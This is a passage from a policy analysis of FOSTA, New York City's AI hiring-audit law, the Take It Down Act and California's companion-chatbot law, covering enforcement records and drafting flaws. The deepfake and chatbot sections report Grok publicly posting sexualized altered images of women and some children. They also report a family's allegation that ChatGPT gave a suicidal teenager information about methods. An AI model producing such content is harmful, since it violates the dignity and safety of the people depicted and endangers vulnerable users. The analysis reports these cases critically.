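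Either FOSTA or the seizure of Backpage could have caused these changes. The government seized the site on 6 April 2018, five days before the law came into force, so its users would have needed somewhere else to advertise even if Congress had not passed FOSTA. A website owner who moved to Europe to avoid prosecution might have been frightened by the new crime or by the arrests of Backpage's executives under older laws. GAO concluded that nobody could separate the effects of the two events.

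An earlier episode suggests that much of the movement would have happened without FOSTA. In 2010, with no new law, Craigslist closed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. The buyers and sellers moved to Backpage, which became the market leader. The seizure of Backpage in 2018 gave Martono an opportunity to take over the market in the same way, and the approaching FOSTA deadline did not deter him from trying.

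People who say that FOSTA backfired often cite a 2019 FBI document. It records that the bureau became much less able to identify and locate trafficking victims and their exploiters after the takedown of Backpage. FBI officials explained to GAO that their agents knew the website well and that Backpage generally answered legal requests for information. Foreign websites may not, and a formal request through another government can take months or years.

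The document is about the seizure of Backpage, which prosecutors carried out under older laws. The investigators would have lost the site's help even if Congress had never passed FOSTA, so the document is weak evidence against the law itself. FOSTA may still have made the problem worse by encouraging other websites to leave the country, and it gave those that stayed a reason to avoid keeping records that could show what they knew.

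### Sex workers' safety and the amount of trafficking

Sex workers' groups had warned that losing online advertising would be dangerous. A woman who advertises online can ask a client for references, look up his phone number and arrange to meet indoors. If she cannot advertise online, she may have to find clients on the street, where she has only moments to judge them, or depend on a pimp.

The best-known evidence comes from *Erased* (2020), a survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf of Hacking//Hustling, a group run by sex workers. They questioned 98 people online and 38 who worked on the street. Nearly three-quarters of the online group said their finances had become less stable after FOSTA and the closure of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients.

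These answers are worrying, but they cannot show how common the problems were. The respondents were not a random sample, and those who had suffered most may have been the most willing to take part. Nobody had asked them the same questions before April 2018, so they had to judge from memory whether violence had increased. The questions also covered the combined effect of the law and the loss of Backpage, which leaves the same difficulty GAO had in separating the two.

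Goldman's *2H 2020 Quick Links, Part 4 (FOSTA)* quotes a study whose economic reasoning points in a similar direction. The study divides sex workers by how easily they could leave the trade. Online platforms had made it easier to work without a coercive manager. When the platforms closed, people with reasonable alternatives could leave for safer work that paid less. People without them stayed and took more risks, which made them easier to exploit. Prostitution could therefore decline overall while becoming more dangerous for those who remained. By its own account, the study had no direct evidence that anyone had left, and only suggestive evidence about the rest.

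Whether FOSTA reduced sex trafficking is even less certain. Representative Ann Wagner, the House bill's main sponsor, said within months that the law had eliminated nearly 90% of sex-trafficking ads. The *Washington Post* checked her claim in August 2018 and found that the number of sex ads had plunged in April but had since largely recovered. The number of ads is also a poor measure of trafficking, because most sex ads do not involve trafficking and those that do seldom reveal it.

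Court cases are not a much better measure. The Human Trafficking Institute, a non-profit that tracks federal prosecutions, recorded fewer new cases involving Backpage after April 2018 and more involving other platforms, which supports GAO's account of where traffickers went. But the institute warns that its figures do not reflect how common trafficking is, and the number of cases also depends on how many agents and prosecutors are available. If traffickers became harder to find, prosecutions would fall even if the number of victims stayed the same.

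A better study would compare places or groups that the law affected differently, as Funk did with the Swiss cantons. FOSTA applied to the whole country at once, so no American state can serve as a comparison. Other countries might, because Backpage closed there too but FOSTA is an American law. However, many of the websites people use in those countries are American, so FOSTA affected them as well. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would have the government study the law's effects on sex workers, which supporters see as a first step towards repeal. Reason's *FOSTA* page reported the bill's reintroduction in December 2024, more than six years after the law came into force.

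### How symbolic was FOSTA?

FOSTA was not symbolic in its design. Unlike Norway's housemaid act, which had no effective means of enforcement, it threatens website owners with up to 25 years in prison and gives the job of prosecuting them to a department that already had experience of such cases. Its main design weakness is that it makes it hard for survivors to sue websites. *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA*, by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group that fought for the law, attributes this to a phrase that Congress included at the technology industry's request. Courts have interpreted the phrase to require survivors to show that the website's own conduct was criminal, which is difficult without the investigative powers of the police. The group knows of only one company, Salesforce, that anyone has successfully sued under FOSTA, and it now wants Congress to repeal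 Section 230 altogether.

The motives behind FOSTA were mixed. Voting against a bill to fight sex trafficking would have been hard to explain to constituents, which makes the lopsided votes look like position-taking. But survivors and their supporters had campaigned for about ten years to be able to sue, and technology companies lobbied over the details, which suggests that both groups expected the bill to have practical effects.

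The law's two main parts had different results. The new federal crime added little to what prosecutors could already do. They had charged Backpage without it, and they used older laws in five of the six later cases GAO found. The new crime's known benefits are a longer sentence for Martono and an extra charge in similar cases. At least up to March 2021, its results as a federal tool against websites were close to symbolic.

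The loss of immunity changed what companies did. Federal prosecutors could always have charged Craigslist if they had evidence of a crime, but Craigslist kept its personal ads until Congress exposed it to state prosecutors and private lawsuits. A company cannot easily predict what 50 states and an unknown number of private lawyers will do. If that uncertainty worried Craigslist, the threat worked even though most of the later lawsuits against other companies failed.

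## New York City's law on AI hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants. An employer can use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias and the employer has published the results. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. No government had required bias audits of commercial software before.

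For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports checked 391 employers a few months later and found that 18 had posted an audit. In the law's first two years, the department received two complaints about hiring tools. As with FOSTA, these low numbers are hard to interpret, in this case because outsiders usually can't tell whether the law applies to a given employer.

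### What an employer has to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) contains the law and the department's rules for applying it, which cover employers and employment agencies that use a tool to screen applicants for jobs in the city or employees for promotion. The employer must have had the tool audited within the past year and must post a summary of the audit online. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

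The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree. An applicant who distrusts the software may have to apply elsewhere.

The law places all these duties on the employer and none on the company that made the software, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Yet most employers rent their tools from such companies and cannot see how they work.

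The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. In practice fines start at $375, according to Gibson Dunn's *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Each day of use without a valid audit is a new violation, so at $1,500 a day a full year would cost $547,500. Failing to notify a candidate is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* notes that the law doesn't specify whether fines multiply with the number of applicants, job postings or tools, so an employer cannot easily calculate the fine for a breach. Applicants cannot sue under this law, though they keep their rights under other laws.

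### When the law applies to a tool

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in an employment decision. The Council left that phrase undefined. Under the department's rules, a tool meets the test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives its output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

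Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a program ranks their résumés from best to worst. Whether the employer needs an audit depends on how it uses the ranking.

| What the employer does | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| Invites the top 50 to interview automatically | Yes, because nothing but the ranking counts |
| Has a recruiter read the top 50 and choose whom to interview | Yes, because the ranking alone eliminated the other 450 |
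| Has a recruiter read all 500, with the ranking counting for 40% of the decision, and experience and education for 30% each | Yes, because the ranking counts for more than any other factor |
| Does the same, but each factor counts for a third | No |

Giving a human the final say is therefore not enough to escape the law. A recruiter who reads only the résumés that the program puts at the top is still using it to screen people out. People often describe the law as less strict than it is. In *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, for instance, the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that a company need only claim some human involvement to avoid it.

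But an applicant can't tell the last two rows of the table apart, and perhaps the recruiter can't either. A recruiter who sees that the program ranked someone 480th may read that résumé less generously, whatever weight company policy gives the ranking. The employer decides how to describe its own process, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that description. As a result, the same program can rank the same applicant at two companies, only one of which has had it audited.

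### How auditors measure bias

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates what share of each group it selected, then divides that by the share for the most selected group:

*impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

In a made-up example in New York City's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). The ratio for Black applicants is their selection rate divided by that of white applicants, the group with the highest rate, which gives 0.84. American regulators have long used four-fifths, or 0.8, as a rule of thumb. A ratio below that suggests possible discrimination and a need to investigate, but it isn't proof.

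The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the same example, the tool selects seven of the 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is statistically sensible but hides how the tool treats some of the people most likely to face discrimination. In the audits collected for *Null Compliance*, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

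For tools that score applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The rules give the example of a "culture fit" score on which 12 of 16 Hispanic men and 3 of 12 Asian women are above the median, a ratio of 0.33. This method can miss disparities when an employer selects few applicants. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could have equal shares above the median but very different interview rates, and the audit would still report a ratio of 1.0, which indicates no disparity.

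*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can leave some periods out of the data if they disclose it. The required tests cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit under Local Law 144 does not have to look for age bias. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

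DCWP confirms that Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on even a very bad ratio. An employer could publish the 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination, but DCWP doesn't enforce those and passes such complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The Council apparently hoped that published audits would lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would then demand fairer tools or stop using them. That can happen only if employers post the audits and applicants find and understand them.

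### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance*, researchers trained 155 Cornell students to search for audits and notices as a keen applicant would. They started with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, then added well-known internship providers and employers that had posted audits in an earlier pilot study. They removed companies far from New York and chose 391 of the rest at random. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

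| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Employers that hire Cornell graduates offer mostly professional jobs, so the figures may not apply to shops or warehouses. Including employers already known to have posted an audit would tend to inflate the measured rate of posting.

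But the absence of an audit doesn't prove a violation. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have emailed its notice to applicants, as the rules allow, and the students couldn't see it because they didn't apply for the jobs. It may have posted its documents somewhere obscure. Other possible reasons look worse. The employer may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be keeping an audit private. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

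Of the 26 employers that replied when asked directly, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right, but only someone with the power to demand documents could check.

The audits that employers did post had suspiciously good results. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

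A company's lawyers might advise against posting a bad result because a rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit, which might cost far more than the city's fines. An employer that posts nothing risks only a modest penalty that the city is unlikely to impose. The EPA's staff avoided listing toxic pollutants for a similar reason.

Applicants got little from the audits that did appear. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without finding what they wanted. Fewer than a third of the documents they took for audits were audits. None of the reports had enough explanation of its figures to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant would also need to know how biased the employer's human recruiters were, which no law requires anyone to publish.

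### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools during the review period.

The Comptroller's staff tried to file complaints themselves by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the matter up with the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

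The department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool and to explain the suspected violation. An applicant whom the employer never notified probably doesn't know that a tool exists, and better telephone operators would not have solved that problem. Such an applicant has less information than Norway's housemaids, who knew how many hours they had worked.

The department carried out one review of its own, covering 32 companies, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. Outside researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits, so the department's review left out employers that had published nothing and covered only those that had at least tried to comply.

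In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so gains if employers expect tougher enforcement. It promised to track complaints properly, train staff and get technical help. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had found. Without such an investigation, the department's lack of evidence is a poor guide to how common violations are.

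Neither the law firm's nor the consultant's summary of the Comptroller's review mentions a fine. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions as rare and say the department didn't check whether employers had fixed the problems.

The prospects for enforcement improved in 2026. Under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, the department got more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the FTC. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described enforcing existing laws as a central part of Levine's strategy for AI. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though it gives more attention to pricing and subscriptions.

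In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would run a complaints website, reach out to the public and recommend enforcement, but could not issue fines itself. The bill addresses the misdirected calls but, as Hoodline describes it, would not change which hiring tools need an audit.

### Drafting, resources or intent?

Limited resources explain only part of the department's failure. A small agency cannot investigate thousands of employers, but it could have used its own checklist with little effort. The Comptroller's staff found that the department had not done so and had not consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

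The department also chose to wait for complaints. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale. If Levine uses these powers and starts finding violations without any change in the law, that would suggest the earlier problem was mainly a lack of money and will.

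The drafting is a deeper problem, because the department's rules exclude some tools that the Council's phrase "substantially assist" could reasonably cover, such as a ranking that counts for a third of a decision. The department revised its definition of a covered tool in December 2022, after hearing from employers, law firms, software developers and campaigners, and said it wanted "greater focus". This revision looks like a concession to business, but the department widened another part of the definition in the final rules, so the record doesn't show that it steadily weakened the law.

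There is little sign that the Council wanted the law to fail. Requiring publication without setting a minimum ratio could have been a compromise, a cautious first step or a gesture, and the text would be the same in each case. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the department was unwilling to enforce the law, because it refused to look for violations even after the Comptroller's staff had found some.

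More inspectors could get more audits published, but under this law they could not make an employer act on a bad one. *Null Compliance* proposes covering any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. That would remove the difference between the last two rows of the résumé example. Its other suggestions include a single public archive of audits and a minimum acceptable ratio. An archive would be cheap and would let researchers follow a tool's results from year to year. A minimum ratio is riskier because employers might adjust their data to meet it, but it would give a bad audit a consequence.

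### What the law did achieve

*Null Compliance* criticizes the law but describes it as a start. The paper sees the law's main benefit as making employers who rent hiring software measure what it does, and sometimes ask whether they need it.

Some employers decided not to use AI hiring tools in New York. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. An employment lawyer told Columbia News Service that clients had given up AI tools they were already using, at a time when the city had brought no enforcement actions. The law deterred these employers without prosecution, as happened when Craigslist closed its personal ads. It is less clear that applicants gained, because the employers went back to human recruiters, who have biases of their own. The lawyer's clients said they worried about reaching fewer diverse candidates, though they had an interest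 in saying so. They were particularly worried about finance, where firms have often hired through alumni networks and word of mouth.

The law also created work for auditors and made some information public for the first time. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports. That is few for a city of New York's size, but the reports gave researchers real results to study and auditors methods to debate. The auditing firm Eticas built software to automate the required tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), by the firm's founder and its lead data scientist, explains the law's limitations to other cities and states that want to pass similar laws.

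Those lessons also matter for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI developers, which rely partly on disclosure too. A legislature that copied Local Law 144 unchanged would probably get the same result. Schellmann told Columbia News Service, "It looks like we're regulating AI, when, in reality, so few companies comply." Schellmann may be right that few companies comply, but under this law nobody can count the ones that should have complied and didn't.

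## Laws on intimate deepfakes and companion chatbots

American legislators have found it easier to agree on harms that victims can notice and report than on almost anything else to do with AI. A teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her usually finds out and can show the picture to the police, whereas a job applicant in New York often cannot tell that software has ranked them. Legislators have passed many laws on sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) and, more recently, on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner.

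The most important of these laws is the federal Take It Down Act of 2025. It criminalizes publishing real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent and requires websites to remove them on request.

### The crime and the duty to remove images

The Act calls a fake intimate image of an identifiable person a "digital forgery". To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, prosecutors must show that:

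- the person depicted did not consent;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or the image did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such an image, but not to make one and keep it.

The statute also requires that a reasonable person be unable to tell the forgery from a real image, so a defendant could argue that crude fakes fall outside the law. Beck, in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, describes an Ohio woman who knew that videos of her were fake because they looked glossy and the body was not hers. The man who sent them pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to decide whether the law covered them.

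The second part of the Act applies to websites and apps that mainly carry material posted by their users. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to give people a way to request the removal of an intimate image. They must take down the image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces these requirements, and a platform that breaks them can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

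Most criticism of the Act concerns its takedown rule. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the law professor Jess Miers accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform risks a large fine if it leaves an image up, but the Act protects it from being sued if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Act also gives the person who posted the image no formal way to object. With only 48 hours to decide, a cautious company may remove whatever anyone complains about, including news photographs and legal pornography. President Trump added to this worry in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too.

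The Act requires a signed request and a statement of good faith, which should discourage some false complaints. But the incentive is much like the one that led Craigslist to close its personal ads. If Miers is right, the law is not symbolic, because it will change what platforms do, perhaps too much.

### The campaign and the votes

In October 2023, boys at a high school in Texas and another in New Jersey used "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, on pictures of their classmates. Two of the victims, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, both 14 at the time, later campaigned with their families for a federal law. Berry's mother had spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the images, and Senator Ted Cruz says the company acted only after his office called. The 48-hour deadline is a direct response to that experience.

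Cruz, a Republican, introduced the bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Melania Trump promoted it. Senator Cory Booker held it up because he thought some of its language was vague and its criminal penalties were too broad, but he gave way under public pressure. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, a procedure in which a bill passes without individual votes if no senator objects. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

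As with FOSTA, the vote margin shows mainly that opposing the bill would have been awkward. The endorsements from Meta, Snap, TikTok and X are more informative. They suggest that these companies did not expect the bill to burden them much, perhaps because large platforms already had teams that removed such images. A smaller website with no such team would have more to do.

Almost every state already had some law on deepfakes before Congress acted. But state laws differ, and Ohio, for example, had none specific to deepfakes. States also struggle to make websites based elsewhere remove content. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* lists the FTC's wider jurisdiction as one of the Act's main benefits. This is a respectable reason for a federal law, though it applies more to the removal duty than to the crime.

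### The enforcement record

Federal prosecutors are known to have charged three people with the new crime and convicted one of them.

| When | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries and to older crimes | 15 years in prison |
| May 2026 | Prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez | Up to two years each if convicted |
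| May 2026 | The FTC began enforcing the removal duty and opened a website for complaints | No known lawsuit |
| June 2026 | The Justice Department seized the addresses of two deepfake websites | Sites offline, and one arrest in France |
| After May 2026 | The FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" companies | No penalty |

FOSTA's first 19 months, by comparison, produced one known charge, which ended in an acquittal.

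Beck's review of cases in July 2026 counted three federal defendants, and no more have come to light since. Three is a minimum, because a charge could go unnoticed, as FOSTA's first one did, if prosecutors added it to a longer list in a case about something else.

The seizure of CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com may have helped more people than any of the prosecutions. The sites carried hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of women, including politicians, journalists and athletes, and let visitors search by tags such as "rape" and "degradation". After Italian police told the American authorities about the sites, a federal judge found probable cause that they were being used to break the new law and issued a warrant to seize them. American investigators then shared their evidence with the French, who arrested a man in Nice under French law. The Act helped to close sites whose alleged operator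 American courts could not easily try, though anyone with copies of the images could post them at a new address.

The FTC has been less active. It told the "nudify" companies by letter that they appeared to be breaking the law, because their platforms gave victims no way to request the removal of images. The template for the letters states that they are not a formal finding. The removal duty is also limited, since a "nudify" company could apparently comply by adding a form to its website and go on making fake nudes. The agency has written to large platforms as well, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. In September 2026, the FTC was still explaining to the public how to report a platform that misses the deadline.

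Congress gave the FTC this work without giving it more staff. CyberScoop (2025) reported that in May 2025 the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a House committee what staff and technology it would need. Yet in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC planned to cut consumer-protection staff from 583 to 551 and the consumer-protection budget from $213 million to $195 million. Congress gave the whole agency $383.6 million for 2026, about a tenth less than the year before. For 2027 the FTC has asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 staff, which would roughly restore the earlier level. The consumer-protection staff also handle every other kind of consumer fraud, and in 2025 they received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls alone.

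It is too early to say that the FTC has neglected the law, because the removal duty has been in force for less than seven months. There might also be few lawsuits because platforms are obeying. The best evidence would be the share of valid requests that platforms meet within 48 hours, but the Act doesn't require them to publish it. The FTC should at least be able to use the complaints website to decide which companies to look at first. A complaint is easy to check because the FTC only has to find out when a request arrived and whether the image is still there, while the department that enforces New York's hiring law has to work out how much weight an employer gave a ranking.

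### Did prosecutors need a new crime?

The law's sponsors celebrated Strahler's conviction. Cruz said that because of the Act, Big Tech can no longer turn a blind eye, but prosecutors charged no technology company in the case. The case is also a poor test of whether prosecutors needed the Act.

Strahler harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used them to make pornographic videos of his victims. He sent one, which depicted a woman having sex with her father, to her co-workers. He also demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers, threatened rape, and posted AI-generated sexual images of boys from his neighbourhood, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

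Most of this happened before the Take It Down Act existed, so the new crime could apply only to what he published in the last few weeks, after 19 May 2025. He also pleaded guilty to two counts of cyberstalking and one of producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Cole (2026) credited the new law in the headline of a report on the 15-year sentence, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, but a single count under the Act carries at most three years. At least 12 of the 15 years must therefore rest on older laws, and he would have gone to prison for a long time without the Act.

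In the Brooklyn cases, by contrast, the new crime is the only one named in the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Federal cyberstalking law requires intent to harass, intimidate or do something similar to a particular person, and a man who posts fakes to entertain strangers may never contact the women in them. Shannon allegedly published at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography showing about 90 women, and Hernandez allegedly published 113 albums showing about 50. Many of the women were actresses, singers or politicians, but Hernandez also allegedly used pictures of people who were not famous.

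| Conduct | Older federal law | What the Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Making or sharing sexual images of real children with AI | Child-pornography and obscenity laws, with much longer sentences | Little in serious cases |
| Using fake nudes to torment a particular adult | Cyberstalking, usually up to five years | A charge that needs no repeated harassment |
| Posting fake nudes of adults for strangers to look at | Obscenity law, which prosecutors rarely use for images of adults | A crime that fits the conduct |

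Other cases support the first two rows. In July 2026, an Iowa man, Jack Erselius, was sentenced to 15 years for child pornography and 11 counts of cyberstalking after making AI images of real girls with their clothes removed (Justice Department, 2026). An Ohio man got 14 years for morphing images of real children into child pornography. A New Yorker accused of posting AI-generated nudes of a college student in early 2025, before the Act, faces one count of cyberstalking.

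So the Act filled a gap, though a narrower one than its supporters imply. It is most useful for adults whose images end up on pornography sites, and it carries a fairly light sentence. It may be weakest in the kind of case that led to it. Beck doubts that federal prosecutors will do much about isolated incidents, such as a boy who makes one picture of a classmate, because they have so far prosecuted people with dozens of victims or a long history of harassment. A 15-year-old offender is also more likely to come before a school or a state juvenile court than a federal judge, so for a victim like Berry, the Act's removal duty matters more than its criminal penalties.

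Victims cannot sue under the Act. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over the sharing of real intimate images, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers forgeries. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that the Senate passed in January 2026 during a scandal over Grok, would settle this by letting victims sue over AI-generated intimate images. Campaigners have still had to lobby the House to pass it.

### Grok and the limits of the Act

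Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that if they replied to someone's photograph and asked Grok to put the person in a bikini, it would post the altered picture publicly. They did this to large numbers of women and to some children. Musk at first joined in, asking for a picture of himself in a bikini. As criticism grew, he said that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences", according to Techdirt.

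The Take It Down Act was then more than seven months old, but much of this was outside it, for several reasons.

The Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct. A person in a bikini is not nude, though such a picture can be as humiliating as a nude one. Some of Grok's pictures went further, but many probably did not meet the Act's definition.

The crime also applies to whoever knowingly publishes an image. A user who asked for a picture and saw Grok post it might count as the publisher, and so might xAI, whose software made the picture and posted it from Grok's own account. But it would be hard to prove that xAI knew about any particular image. Congress wrote the Act for the ordinary case, in which a person makes the image and a company merely hosts it.

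Finally, X had no federal duty to remove the pictures until May 2026. Even with that duty in force, each victim would have had to find her picture and report it, and Grok could have made a new one in seconds.

Police arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them. Those arrests were for child sexual abuse material, which was illegal long before the Act. Some people have also sued xAI over images of themselves, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its users.

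Some states and cities have since targeted the tools used to make deepfakes. San Francisco's city attorney told Apple and Google in July to remove 13 "nudify" apps from their stores. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and xAI has asked a federal court to block the ban. Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, has no sympathy for xAI but thinks it should win because the law is written so broadly that it restricts lawful speech. He would rather let people shun those who use such apps, though he admits that norms take time to form. Other authorities have continued to target websites. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 sites with fake sexual images of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*).

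### California's companion-chatbot law

Legislators took up companion chatbots after the deaths of several teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide at length with ChatGPT. Their parents sued the companies and testified before Congress. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, also campaigned for a California bill, SB 243, which passed the state senate by 33 votes to 3 and the assembly by 59 to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

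The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, most characters in video games, and simple voice assistants. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can qualify if people are able to use it as a friend. The operator's duties depend on the user:

| User | What the operator must do |
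|---|---|
| Anyone | Say that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might be misled |
| Anyone | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service |
| A user the operator knows is a minor | Say that the chatbot is AI, and by default repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break |
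| A user the operator knows is a minor | Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct |

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction, lawyer's fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Its enforcement therefore doesn't depend on an agency having enough staff, which makes it stronger in design than New York City's hiring law and the Take It Down Act, neither of which lets victims sue.

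Winning such a suit could still be hard. The duties towards children apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to ask. Another law that Newsom signed the same day should make ignorance harder to claim from 2027, because it requires app stores and operating systems to pass on a user's age group. The law on chatbots also requires a protocol on suicide without saying how well it has to work. OpenAI says that ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, while his family says that it also gave him information about methods. A company in that position could argue that it had a protocol and followed it. The family could reply that a protocol that lets such answers through does not prevent them, and the result would depend on how the court read the word "preventing" in the law.

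The best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies were brought under older negligence and product liability law, not SB 243. Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and the Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. A federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed in May 2025, and Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to it, agreed to settle with her and other families in January 2026. Companies were therefore already under pressure from existing law. A family suing over events since January 2026 can add a claim under SB 243, which may help because that claim would not require persuading a court that a chatbot is a product.

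Changes by the companies are just as hard to credit to the law. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which goes much further than the law requires. But the company was also facing several lawsuits and an FTC inquiry, and senators had just introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, before the signing. Since late 2024, Character.AI had also been telling users when they had spent an hour on the site, so it was already doing something similar to the break reminders in SB 243.

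SB 243 may have more effect on companies that nobody has sued. It turns what the leading companies already do into a minimum for the many small companion apps, much as the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments did with the practices of the best-controlled factories. But that minimum is low. Earlier versions of the bill required independent audits and banned designs that reward users at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking. Legislators removed both provisions, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support.

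### From broad bills to single harms

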